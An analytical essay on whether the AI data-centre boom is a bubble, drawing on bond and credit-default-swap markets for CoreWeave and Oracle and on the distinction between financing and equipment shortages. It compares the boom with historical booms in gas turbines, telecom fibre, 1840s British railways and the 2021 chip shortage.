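Higher government rates can't explain much of the rise in CoreWeave's yield either. It rose by more than five percentage points in four months, about as much as the entire yield on ten-year government debt. The general level of rates matters much more for safer projects. Some American data-centre projects with investment-grade bonds had to pay up to 7.2% in October, but that was less than two points above the government's rate, so most of the cost had nothing to do with AI.

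Doubt about final demand seems to have played some part. Oracle's swaps reached a record in July as traders considered whether cheap Chinese models would make renting out computing less profitable. Baker argues that the underlying question is who will pay for the infrastructure, since most of the growth in AI use is in low-cost services. He cites a free Meta app that had almost 11 million downloads in 40 days.

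Other markets looked stronger in October. *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, pointed to strong earnings at the chipmaker TSMC. Chip rents were also high. But B300 rents began to fall at about the time CoreWeave's bonds slumped, and by late November those rents were down 24%. The timing fits two explanations. Bond investors may have expected rents to weaken, or cautious lenders may have made customers more careful about renting.

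Lenders also had reason to doubt whether builders could deliver. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that the company's signed contracts were more than enough to support its debts. Its backlog is $104 billion and its debt was $35.6 billion at the end of June, but part of the backlog depends on CoreWeave having the capacity ready.

Oracle's New Mexico campus has no power because of permit and pipeline problems. Some of the $18 billion of debt for the campus traded at about 84 cents on the dollar in October. If all of it had traded at that price, lenders would have been down about $2.9 billion. The delay may be one reason for the low price, but higher interest rates also lower the price of any existing fixed-rate bond. A rise of one percentage point lowers the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 7%.

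A better test would compare the New Mexico debt with the $14 billion note for Oracle's data centre in Michigan, which will also serve OpenAI. Doubts about OpenAI should lower the price of both. If the New Mexico debt fell further each time the pipeline was delayed while the Michigan note held steady, investors would be reacting to the delay.

The price of Oracle's credit default swaps is a poor guide to Oracle's own credit risk, because it can rise on bad news about another company. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) found that traders were using the swaps to bet against the whole AI boom, or to protect themselves if it ended. Oracle suited this purpose because it had borrowed heavily and had a weaker credit rating than Microsoft or Alphabet.

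Much of the lending has no public price, and CoreWeave's bonds attract attention partly because they do. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* notes that investors can see loans to software companies more easily than the financing of AI infrastructure. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets.

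The October figures suggest that investors were worried mainly about the weakest borrowers. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes CoreWeave as an early warning sign for AI investments, but Greenhaus stressed that the fall was concentrated in its unsecured debt. Lenders with a claim on specific chips and contracts are paid from those first, and unsecured lenders share what remains. Unsecured bonds can therefore become very risky after a modest fall in the company's income, while customers still want AI.

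### How a shortage of money can look like a shortage of equipment

A developer that can't borrow when it needs to often ends up waiting for equipment. Suppose it needs $100 million in June to pay deposits on transformers and switchgear, but its lender hesitates and the money arrives in December. The manufacturer delivers 128 weeks after the deposit, so the equipment comes six months later than planned, or later still if other buyers have joined the queue in the meantime. People at the unfinished site would correctly say that it is waiting for equipment, even though the late loan caused the delay.

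Higher interest rates can stop a project even when a lender is willing. At 8%, the developer of the $40 billion site owes $187 million a month in interest. At 15% it would owe $350 million, or almost $2 billion a year more. Few developers would borrow the whole amount at the rate CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now pay, because loans backed by chips or a good tenant are cheaper. But a company that must borrow even part of its money at such rates may delay its next building until terms improve.

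Some evidence suggests this is already happening. A data-centre executive told the Financial Times that it was "much harder today to finance a data centre", and Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, reported growing fear and exasperation among lenders. Nebius's chief executive said the company had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 GW of planned capacity. If it raises the rest late, its data centres will be delayed even if transformers are available.

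Shortages of equipment and financing also make each other worse. When equipment arrives late, a developer pays interest without collecting rent, so lenders become more cautious about its next site. The developer then orders that site's equipment later and pays more to borrow. After this has happened a few times, it may be impossible to tell which shortage came first.

The date on which a developer paid its equipment deposit can help to show why a project is late. If the developer paid on time and the manufacturer delivered late, equipment was the problem, whereas a late deposit suggests trouble with money or permits. Manufacturers seldom publish these dates, but outsiders could compare hyperscalers with neoclouds building in the same region. Both depend on the same utility and many of the same factories, so if only the neoclouds are late, their finances are the more likely cause, although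 hyperscalers' experience and early orders would explain some of the gap.

Banks may stop lending to sound projects because they have already lent too much to the industry, or they may be the first to notice that a tenant might not pay. If a good tenant is still willing to sign but the developer cannot get a loan at a rate it can afford, finance is scarce. If lenders refuse because the only prospective tenant is a startup with a year's cash, they doubt final demand.

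### Ed Zitron's case for a bubble, and the reply

Ed Zitron, the newsletter writer who drew attention to Sightline's delay forecast, has made the best-known case that the boom is a bubble. In *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026), he argues that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars "to make single-digit billions of dollars maybe, some day". Even that, he says, will happen only if developers build the data centres at scale and OpenAI and Anthropic pay for them. He expects heavy damage if they fail, because nine companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and CoreWeave, make up 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100. Shares were 37.9% of American household wealth in the second quarter of 2026.

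The "single-digit billions" figure can't be revenue, because Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter. It is more defensible as profit, since Anthropic made a small operating loss that quarter. The share-index figures are useful for judging how much a crash would hurt, but not how likely one is.

Zitron's argument is stronger on where the money comes from. *The AI Demand Bubble*, from his newsletter, argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing accounts for most of the cloud companies' AI revenue growth. Microsoft's accounts support this, because OpenAI provides about 70% of its AI revenue. In *Credit Crunch* he adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will need at least $50 billion of new debt a year, probably with junk ratings, while interest rates are high. Slok describes the same weakness in Fortune (2026), writing that chipmakers and other suppliers earn the profits,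 but their customers must keep raising money or earning more to pay them.

The research firm Gartner estimates that AI data-centre owners must bring in $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 to cover their spending and financing and make a 12% return. If that means the five years from 2026, the average is $1.7 trillion a year. Azure's revenue of $33.2 billion in the September quarter is about $133 billion a year, or 8% of that average, and not all of it comes from AI. Revenue would have to grow very quickly for years. But missing Gartner's target would disappoint shareholders long before it bankrupted the builders, because owners could fall well short of a 12% return and still repay every loan.

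Zitron has been wrong before. In March 2024 he asked whether AI had already peaked, and The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* shows that he repeatedly predicted it would not get much better, though it has improved enormously since. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* checks his suggestion that Google, Meta and Microsoft were dying and had run out of ways to grow. Microsoft's revenue then grew 15% in 2024, 17% in 2025 and 18% in the first half of 2026. These errors are a good reason to distrust his timing and his judgement of the technology, but the debts he describes in 2026 are on public record.

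Some of Zitron's critics dispute the consequences of the losses more than the losses themselves. Notes on the Crises (2026) argues that AI debt would not cause a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis even in his worst case, in which developers abandon half-built data centres. That may well be right, but lenders to those sites would still lose their money.

Albergotti (2026) argues in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* that a lack of money will not derail AI. The news site Semafor published the article on 16 October, the same week as CoreWeave's slump. Albergotti disagrees with his colleague Liz Hoffman, who had called money the next bottleneck a day earlier. In April, he had reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) that leading AI companies feared they had bought too little computing power.

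Albergotti is right about the largest companies so far. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion five weeks after he wrote, and Amazon has borrowed so much in 2026 that it ranks fourth among the world's bond issuers, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy. Both can keep building even if bond investors become more demanding, but SB Energy and Nebius might not be able to finish the sites they have promised to customers.

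Robbins told The Information that there will always be money to fulfil contracts with "investment-grade" customers, those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Microsoft and Meta are investment-grade, but OpenAI is not if Zitron is right about its rating, and it is the customer behind most of SB Energy's contracts and much of Oracle's new debt. Anthropic had fast-growing revenue to show investors in November, whereas OpenAI's growth has reportedly stalled, so OpenAI's next attempt to raise a large sum will be a harder test of Albergotti's claim.

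## Earlier investment booms that ran into shortages

A shortage doesn't rule out a bubble, though some shortages have ended without a crash. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Benchmarks* (2000) reports analysts' warnings that a gas turbine ordered in July 2000 would not arrive until 2004. In January 2002 Calpine, one of America's largest independent power producers, put 34 planned gas power stations on hold, according to ENR's *Calpine Pulls the Plug on Plants* (2002). The rating agency Moody's had cut Calpine's debt to junk a month earlier. Telecom companies also ran short of equipment in 2000, as did Britain's railway builders in the 1840s, and investors in both lost heavily.

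### Gas turbines, 1998 to 2003

The turbine boom is the closest parallel to today's, because the product is the same and the largest seller was GE, the former parent of GE Vernova. Worldwide sales had peaked at 9 to 10 GW a year in the mid-1980s. After 1997 they passed 60 GW, according to RICHES's *Footnote to History*, and manufacturers rationed factory space and demanded non-refundable deposits.

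*Why it happened?*, by Sansom and Schaal, reports that by 2001 American developers planned to add 380 GW of power stations to the existing 750 GW, although the industry usually grew by 2 to 3% a year. At that rate, customers would have needed 14 to 21 years to absorb the new plants, as anyone could have calculated at the time.

Electricity prices soared in California and neighbouring states in 2000 and early 2001, then eased that summer as the economy slowed and people saved power. On 29 October American regulators announced an investigation of the energy trader Enron, and lenders became wary of the whole industry. According to IJGlobal's *Capacity crunch*, developers had been cancelling about 9 GW of projects a month throughout 2001, but they announced even more, so total planned capacity kept growing until November and masked roughly 90 GW of cancellations. Within six months of the Enron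 announcement, developers had dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity.

On 19 December 2001, GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts that turbine orders might fall a "little" in 2002, and that 90% of the units due for delivery that year already had financing and a site, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). But those deliveries reflected decisions customers had made years before. New orders at GE's power business fell 42% in 2002, from $24.5 billion to $14.2 billion. By July 2002 the company was cutting 2,500 jobs, and GE (2002) forecast that American orders and shipments of gas turbines would drop by 80% or more over two years.

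The GE division's order book had also looked reassuring at the end of 2001, when it stood at $28.9 billion, or about 17 months of sales. A year later it was down to $16.7 billion. GE told shareholders that the division's profit still rose 29% in 2002, helped by $0.9 billion that customers paid to get out of contracts. These fees protected GE from losses on cancelled orders but did not stop customers from cancelling. Calpine agreed to pay $109 million to cancel 87 gas turbines and 44 steam turbines, according to GlobalCapital's *Calpine Avoids Turbine Expenditures*. That is less than $1 million a machine, though Calpine had probably lost earlier deposits as well.

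Developers finished most of what they had started, because stopping would have cost more. American companies therefore opened a record amount of the most efficient type of gas plant in 2002 and 2003, after orders had collapsed (EIA 2022). Owners expected these plants to run 50 to 70% of the time, but they ran about 34% of the time in 2003, according to *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011) by EIA, the official US energy statistics agency. EIA attributes this partly to expensive gas, so overbuilding was not the only cause. The power company Calpine filed for bankruptcy in 2005.

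In July 2000 some analysts expected a lack of turbines to cause an electricity shortage, but the consultancy RDI rightly disagreed. In 2002, after developers had postponed almost 100 GW of projects, the trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported fears that the postponements would lead to a shortage, but the plants already under construction were more than enough to prevent one.

### Telecom equipment and optical fibre, 1999 to 2001

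American telecom companies began rushing to build networks in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation, and the bust started in 2000 (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003, *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*). So many companies were digging up Washington, D.C., to lay cable that the mayor suspended trenching. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant who remembers each company laying fibre beside what another had laid the month before. Companies had problems with permits while they were overbuilding in the same streets.

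Cisco, which made equipment that directs internet traffic, could not get enough components in 2000. Its finance chief said demand had "consistently exceeded our expectations" for most of that year (Cisco, 2001). To avoid running out, the company stockpiled parts that took a long time to arrive and promised suppliers it would buy more.

Cisco's sales reached $6.7 billion in the quarter to January 2001 (Cisco, 2002). They fell 30% to $4.7 billion in the next quarter and then to $4.3 billion, according to CNN Money's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001). In the first of those two quarters, Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of surplus stock and purchase commitments, almost half that quarter's sales. Cisco attributed this to "a sudden and significant decrease in demand" in its *Selected Financial Data* (2001), but its efforts to overcome the shortage had also made the surplus larger.

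The fibre maker Corning had even less warning. On 20 March 2001 one of its managers expected the world market to grow by 20% that year and said the company's capacity was already sold out, according to *Corning Predicts Continued Growth* (2001). The next quarter, major customers for its photonic components, which handle the light signals in a fibre network, cut their forecasts and cancelled orders. Corning wrote off $4.76 billion on companies it had bought in that business. By the end of the year it had decided to close seven factories and cut about 12,000 jobs.

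Fibre orders slowed later that summer, but prices were still stable in August. Demand then halved worldwide in 2002 and fell by about 65% in North America, according to Converge Digest's *Corning Estimates a 50% Decline in Worldwide Fiber Market for 2002* (2003).

Internet traffic kept growing throughout, but more slowly than the builders had assumed, and the network companies could no longer raise money to keep building. Corning's *Form 10-K* (2002) lists their limited access to capital among the reasons orders had become so hard to predict. Fibre sales therefore collapsed while final demand was still rising.

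### Britain's railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Parliament approved another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. So many companies were building at once that in 1847 they employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers, according to Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias. Iron became more expensive, and locomotive works would take new orders only for delivery several years later.

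Railway promoters had estimated a cost of about £20,000 a mile, but the lines cost more than £30,000. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a general rise in construction costs added perhaps 15 to 25%, largely because the lines were competing for labour and materials. Stations, sidings, rolling stock and other necessities that promoters had left out of their estimates added another 15 to 30%. Shortages therefore explain about half of the overrun, and unrealistic budgets explain the rest.

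The overrun reduced returns less than the lack of traffic did. A line that cost £20,000 a mile to build, took in £2,000 a mile each year and spent 40% of that on running trains would earn 6% on the money invested. If construction cost £30,000 a mile instead, the return would drop to 4%, which is disappointing but not disastrous. But the new lines' revenue was 30 to 40% below forecast, and running costs took half of it. With revenue of £1,300 a mile, the return would have been about 3% even if the line had been built on budget, and about 2% at £30,000 a mile.

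Demand for rail travel never fell. The next table uses figures from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), and the total is the product of the other two columns.

| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |

Total railway revenue rose by more than half in five years, but the network grew to more than two and a half times its original size. An index of railway shares fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849.

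Many people criticised the railway boom at the time, but most of them worried about supply. They asked where the builders would find enough money, workers, rails and locomotives, and many believed the lines would be profitable once finished. Dionysius Lardner published a survey in 1846 from which investors could have worked out that there would be too little traffic, and he predicted the cost per mile almost exactly, but investors ignored him. Arguing about whether companies can build everything they have planned can easily distract people from asking who will use it.

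Shareholders in the 1840s paid for their shares in instalments, and many observers blamed falling share prices solely on companies asking for so much money at once. This comforting explanation helped investors overlook the shortage of traffic. Analysts gave a similar explanation for weak AI bond prices in the summer of 2026, and it may be correct this time.

### Booms and shortages that ended better

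Britain's railway boom of the 1830s was about half the size of the one in the 1840s. Engineers typically spent twice what they had estimated, share prices collapsed, and sceptics accused the companies of faking their profits. But the lines attracted enough traffic to be profitable, and within a few years investors decided that the sell-off had been premature. An observer in 1838 who read the cost overruns as a sign of a bubble would have been wrong, even though they were larger than those of the 1840s. The success also did harm, because it led investors to ignore the same warnings ten years later.

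The chip shortage of 2021 hit carmakers that had cancelled orders early in the pandemic. When car sales recovered, chip factories were busy supplying the makers of computers and phones. The US Department of Commerce found that the median chip buyer's stock of important chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Many buyers responded by ordering extra.

For carmakers, the shortage eased without a slump. Americans bought about 13.8 million new cars and light trucks in 2022 and 15.5 million in 2023, because many customers had been waiting for a vehicle. Computer and phone sales, by contrast, dropped in 2022 because customers had bought early, during the lockdowns, and the extra chips were still arriving. That August, Nvidia announced charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for surplus stock, and the memory-chip glut described earlier followed. Worldwide chip sales fell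 about 8% in 2023 but reached a record the next year.

The car market held up and the computer market slumped because final customers were still waiting for cars, but not for computers, when chip supply recovered. The severity of the shortage does not explain the difference, since both products used chips from the same strained industry.

### Which signs turned first

The table puts the four main episodes side by side. Telecom share prices are represented by the Nasdaq index, which peaked in March 2000.

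| Episode | Evidence of shortage | Turned first | Turned next | Turned last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | Dearer iron and labour, locomotive works full for years | Share prices, July 1845 | Revenue per mile, 1846 | Construction spending, after 1847 |
| Telecom, 1999–2001 | Scarce components, Corning's fibre sold out | Share prices, March 2000 | Sales and orders, early to mid-2001 | Fibre prices, after August 2001 |
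| Gas turbines, 1998–2003 | Waits until 2004 | Electricity prices, summer 2001 | Credit and planned projects, late 2001 | Plant openings, after 2003 |
| Chips, 2021–23 | Under five days' stock | Sales of computers and phones, 2022 | Write-offs of surplus stock, mid-2022 | Industry revenue, 2023 |

Falling share prices were the earliest warning sign. Prices peaked about two years before railway spending did, and almost a year before Cisco's sales fell. But falling prices were also a false alarm in the 1830s, and an investor who sells at every fall will miss some good investments.

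A drop in what customers paid for the finished product was a more specific warning. Railway revenue per mile started falling a year before construction spending peaked, and electricity prices eased a few months before the pipeline of gas plants stopped growing. The equivalents for AI are chip rental prices and spending on tokens.

In the turbine boom, lenders pulled back only weeks before the pipeline peaked, so tighter credit gave little warning. In the autumn of 1847, Britain had a financial panic so severe that the government let the Bank of England break the law to supply cash. But the panic hardly affected railway spending, because the railways were raising most of their money from shareholders, who still expected large profits. Tighter credit is more dangerous for neoclouds than it was for the railways, because neoclouds depend on lenders, as Calpine did.

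Equipment makers' order books, prices and profits were not useful warning signs of falling demand. Corning went from being sold out to having orders cancelled in about three months, and GE's profits were still rising after its orders had collapsed. GE Vernova's reservations for 2031 are therefore weak evidence of whether customers will still want the turbines by then.

The events of 2001 partly fit theCUBE Research's view that the AI bubble will burst if scarcity ends before usage and cash flow catch up. Electricity had become cheaper before developers gave up their projects. But turbines were still scarce, and GE was still shipping them as fast as it could. Investors may therefore lose confidence if computing becomes plentiful, even while transformers and turbines are still hard to get.

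### How the AI boom differs

Calpine expected about $4.38 billion of cash in 2002 and needed about $4.36 billion, IJGlobal reports. Today's largest buyers are much richer. Amazon or Microsoft could lose the cost of several data centres and survive, so a wave of bankruptcies among the largest buyers is unlikely, but they could still cut their orders. Early in 2002 a Lehman Brothers banker named Duke Energy among the power companies that were "doing fine". Modern Power Systems later listed Duke among those postponing projects to protect their credit ratings. A profitable company can cut its spending faster than a struggling one, because it depends less on finishing a site to pay its debts.

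AI chips also lose value much faster than track, fibre or power stations. On Epoch AI's figures, the owner of an AI data centre needs to recover about 20 cents a year for each dollar invested, mostly because of the computers. A railway that lasts 40 years needs only 8 or 9 cents at an 8% return. Many gas plants that stood idle in 2003 were busier by 2011, after shale gas had made their fuel cheap, but the owner of an idle AI chip can't wait eight years for demand to recover. Because chips lose value so quickly, a surplus of them should clear sooner than a surplus of fibre, and the buildings and grid connections would still be useful.

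Customers are using nearly all the AI capacity that is ready, whereas much of the fibre laid in the 1990s carried no traffic for years. This is the best argument that today's boom is sounder than the telecom boom. It is weaker when today's boom is compared with those in railways and power stations, where existing capacity was busy until the new capacity opened. British railways earned more per mile in 1845 than in any later year of that decade, and in early 2001 California could not get enough electricity.

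AI investment also takes a larger share of the economy than most earlier booms did. Parekh puts the peaks at 0.5% of American output for electrification, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, 2.2% for railroads and 3.6% for AI. The AI figure must include more than the four largest spenders. Their plans for 2026 come to about 2.3% of an economy of roughly $32 trillion, and they will spend some of that money abroad. The British railway boom was even larger relative to the economy. Odlyzko equates spending in 1847 with more than $1 trillion in the American economy of about 2010, or roughly 7% of output.

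A large share makes shortages more likely and any crash more harmful, but it doesn't show whether the customers will come. Anyone could compare the plans for the gas plants with steady growth of 2 to 3% a year. AI has no such baseline, because token use and spending on tokens have been growing at very different rates.

### What a few famous cases cannot prove

Historians and journalists remember booms that ended badly, so a list of famous booms will contain too many crashes. For the same reason, news coverage is a poor guide to why data centres are late. Nobody has counted all the shortages that ended when new factories opened, so we can't use these cases to estimate how likely the AI boom is to end in a crash.

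Three crashes are also too few to establish which sign turns first. Share prices turned first in two of them. But if there were four possible signs, each equally likely to turn first, the same sign would do so in at least two of three crashes about 63% of the time by chance.

The causes of the end of the gas-plant boom are open to dispute. Platt, in *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, blames high gas prices, the California crisis, Enron, too much capacity in some regions and the withdrawal of credit. Without Enron's fraud, developers might have kept building for another year and ended with a larger surplus, or they might have slowed gradually as electricity prices fell.
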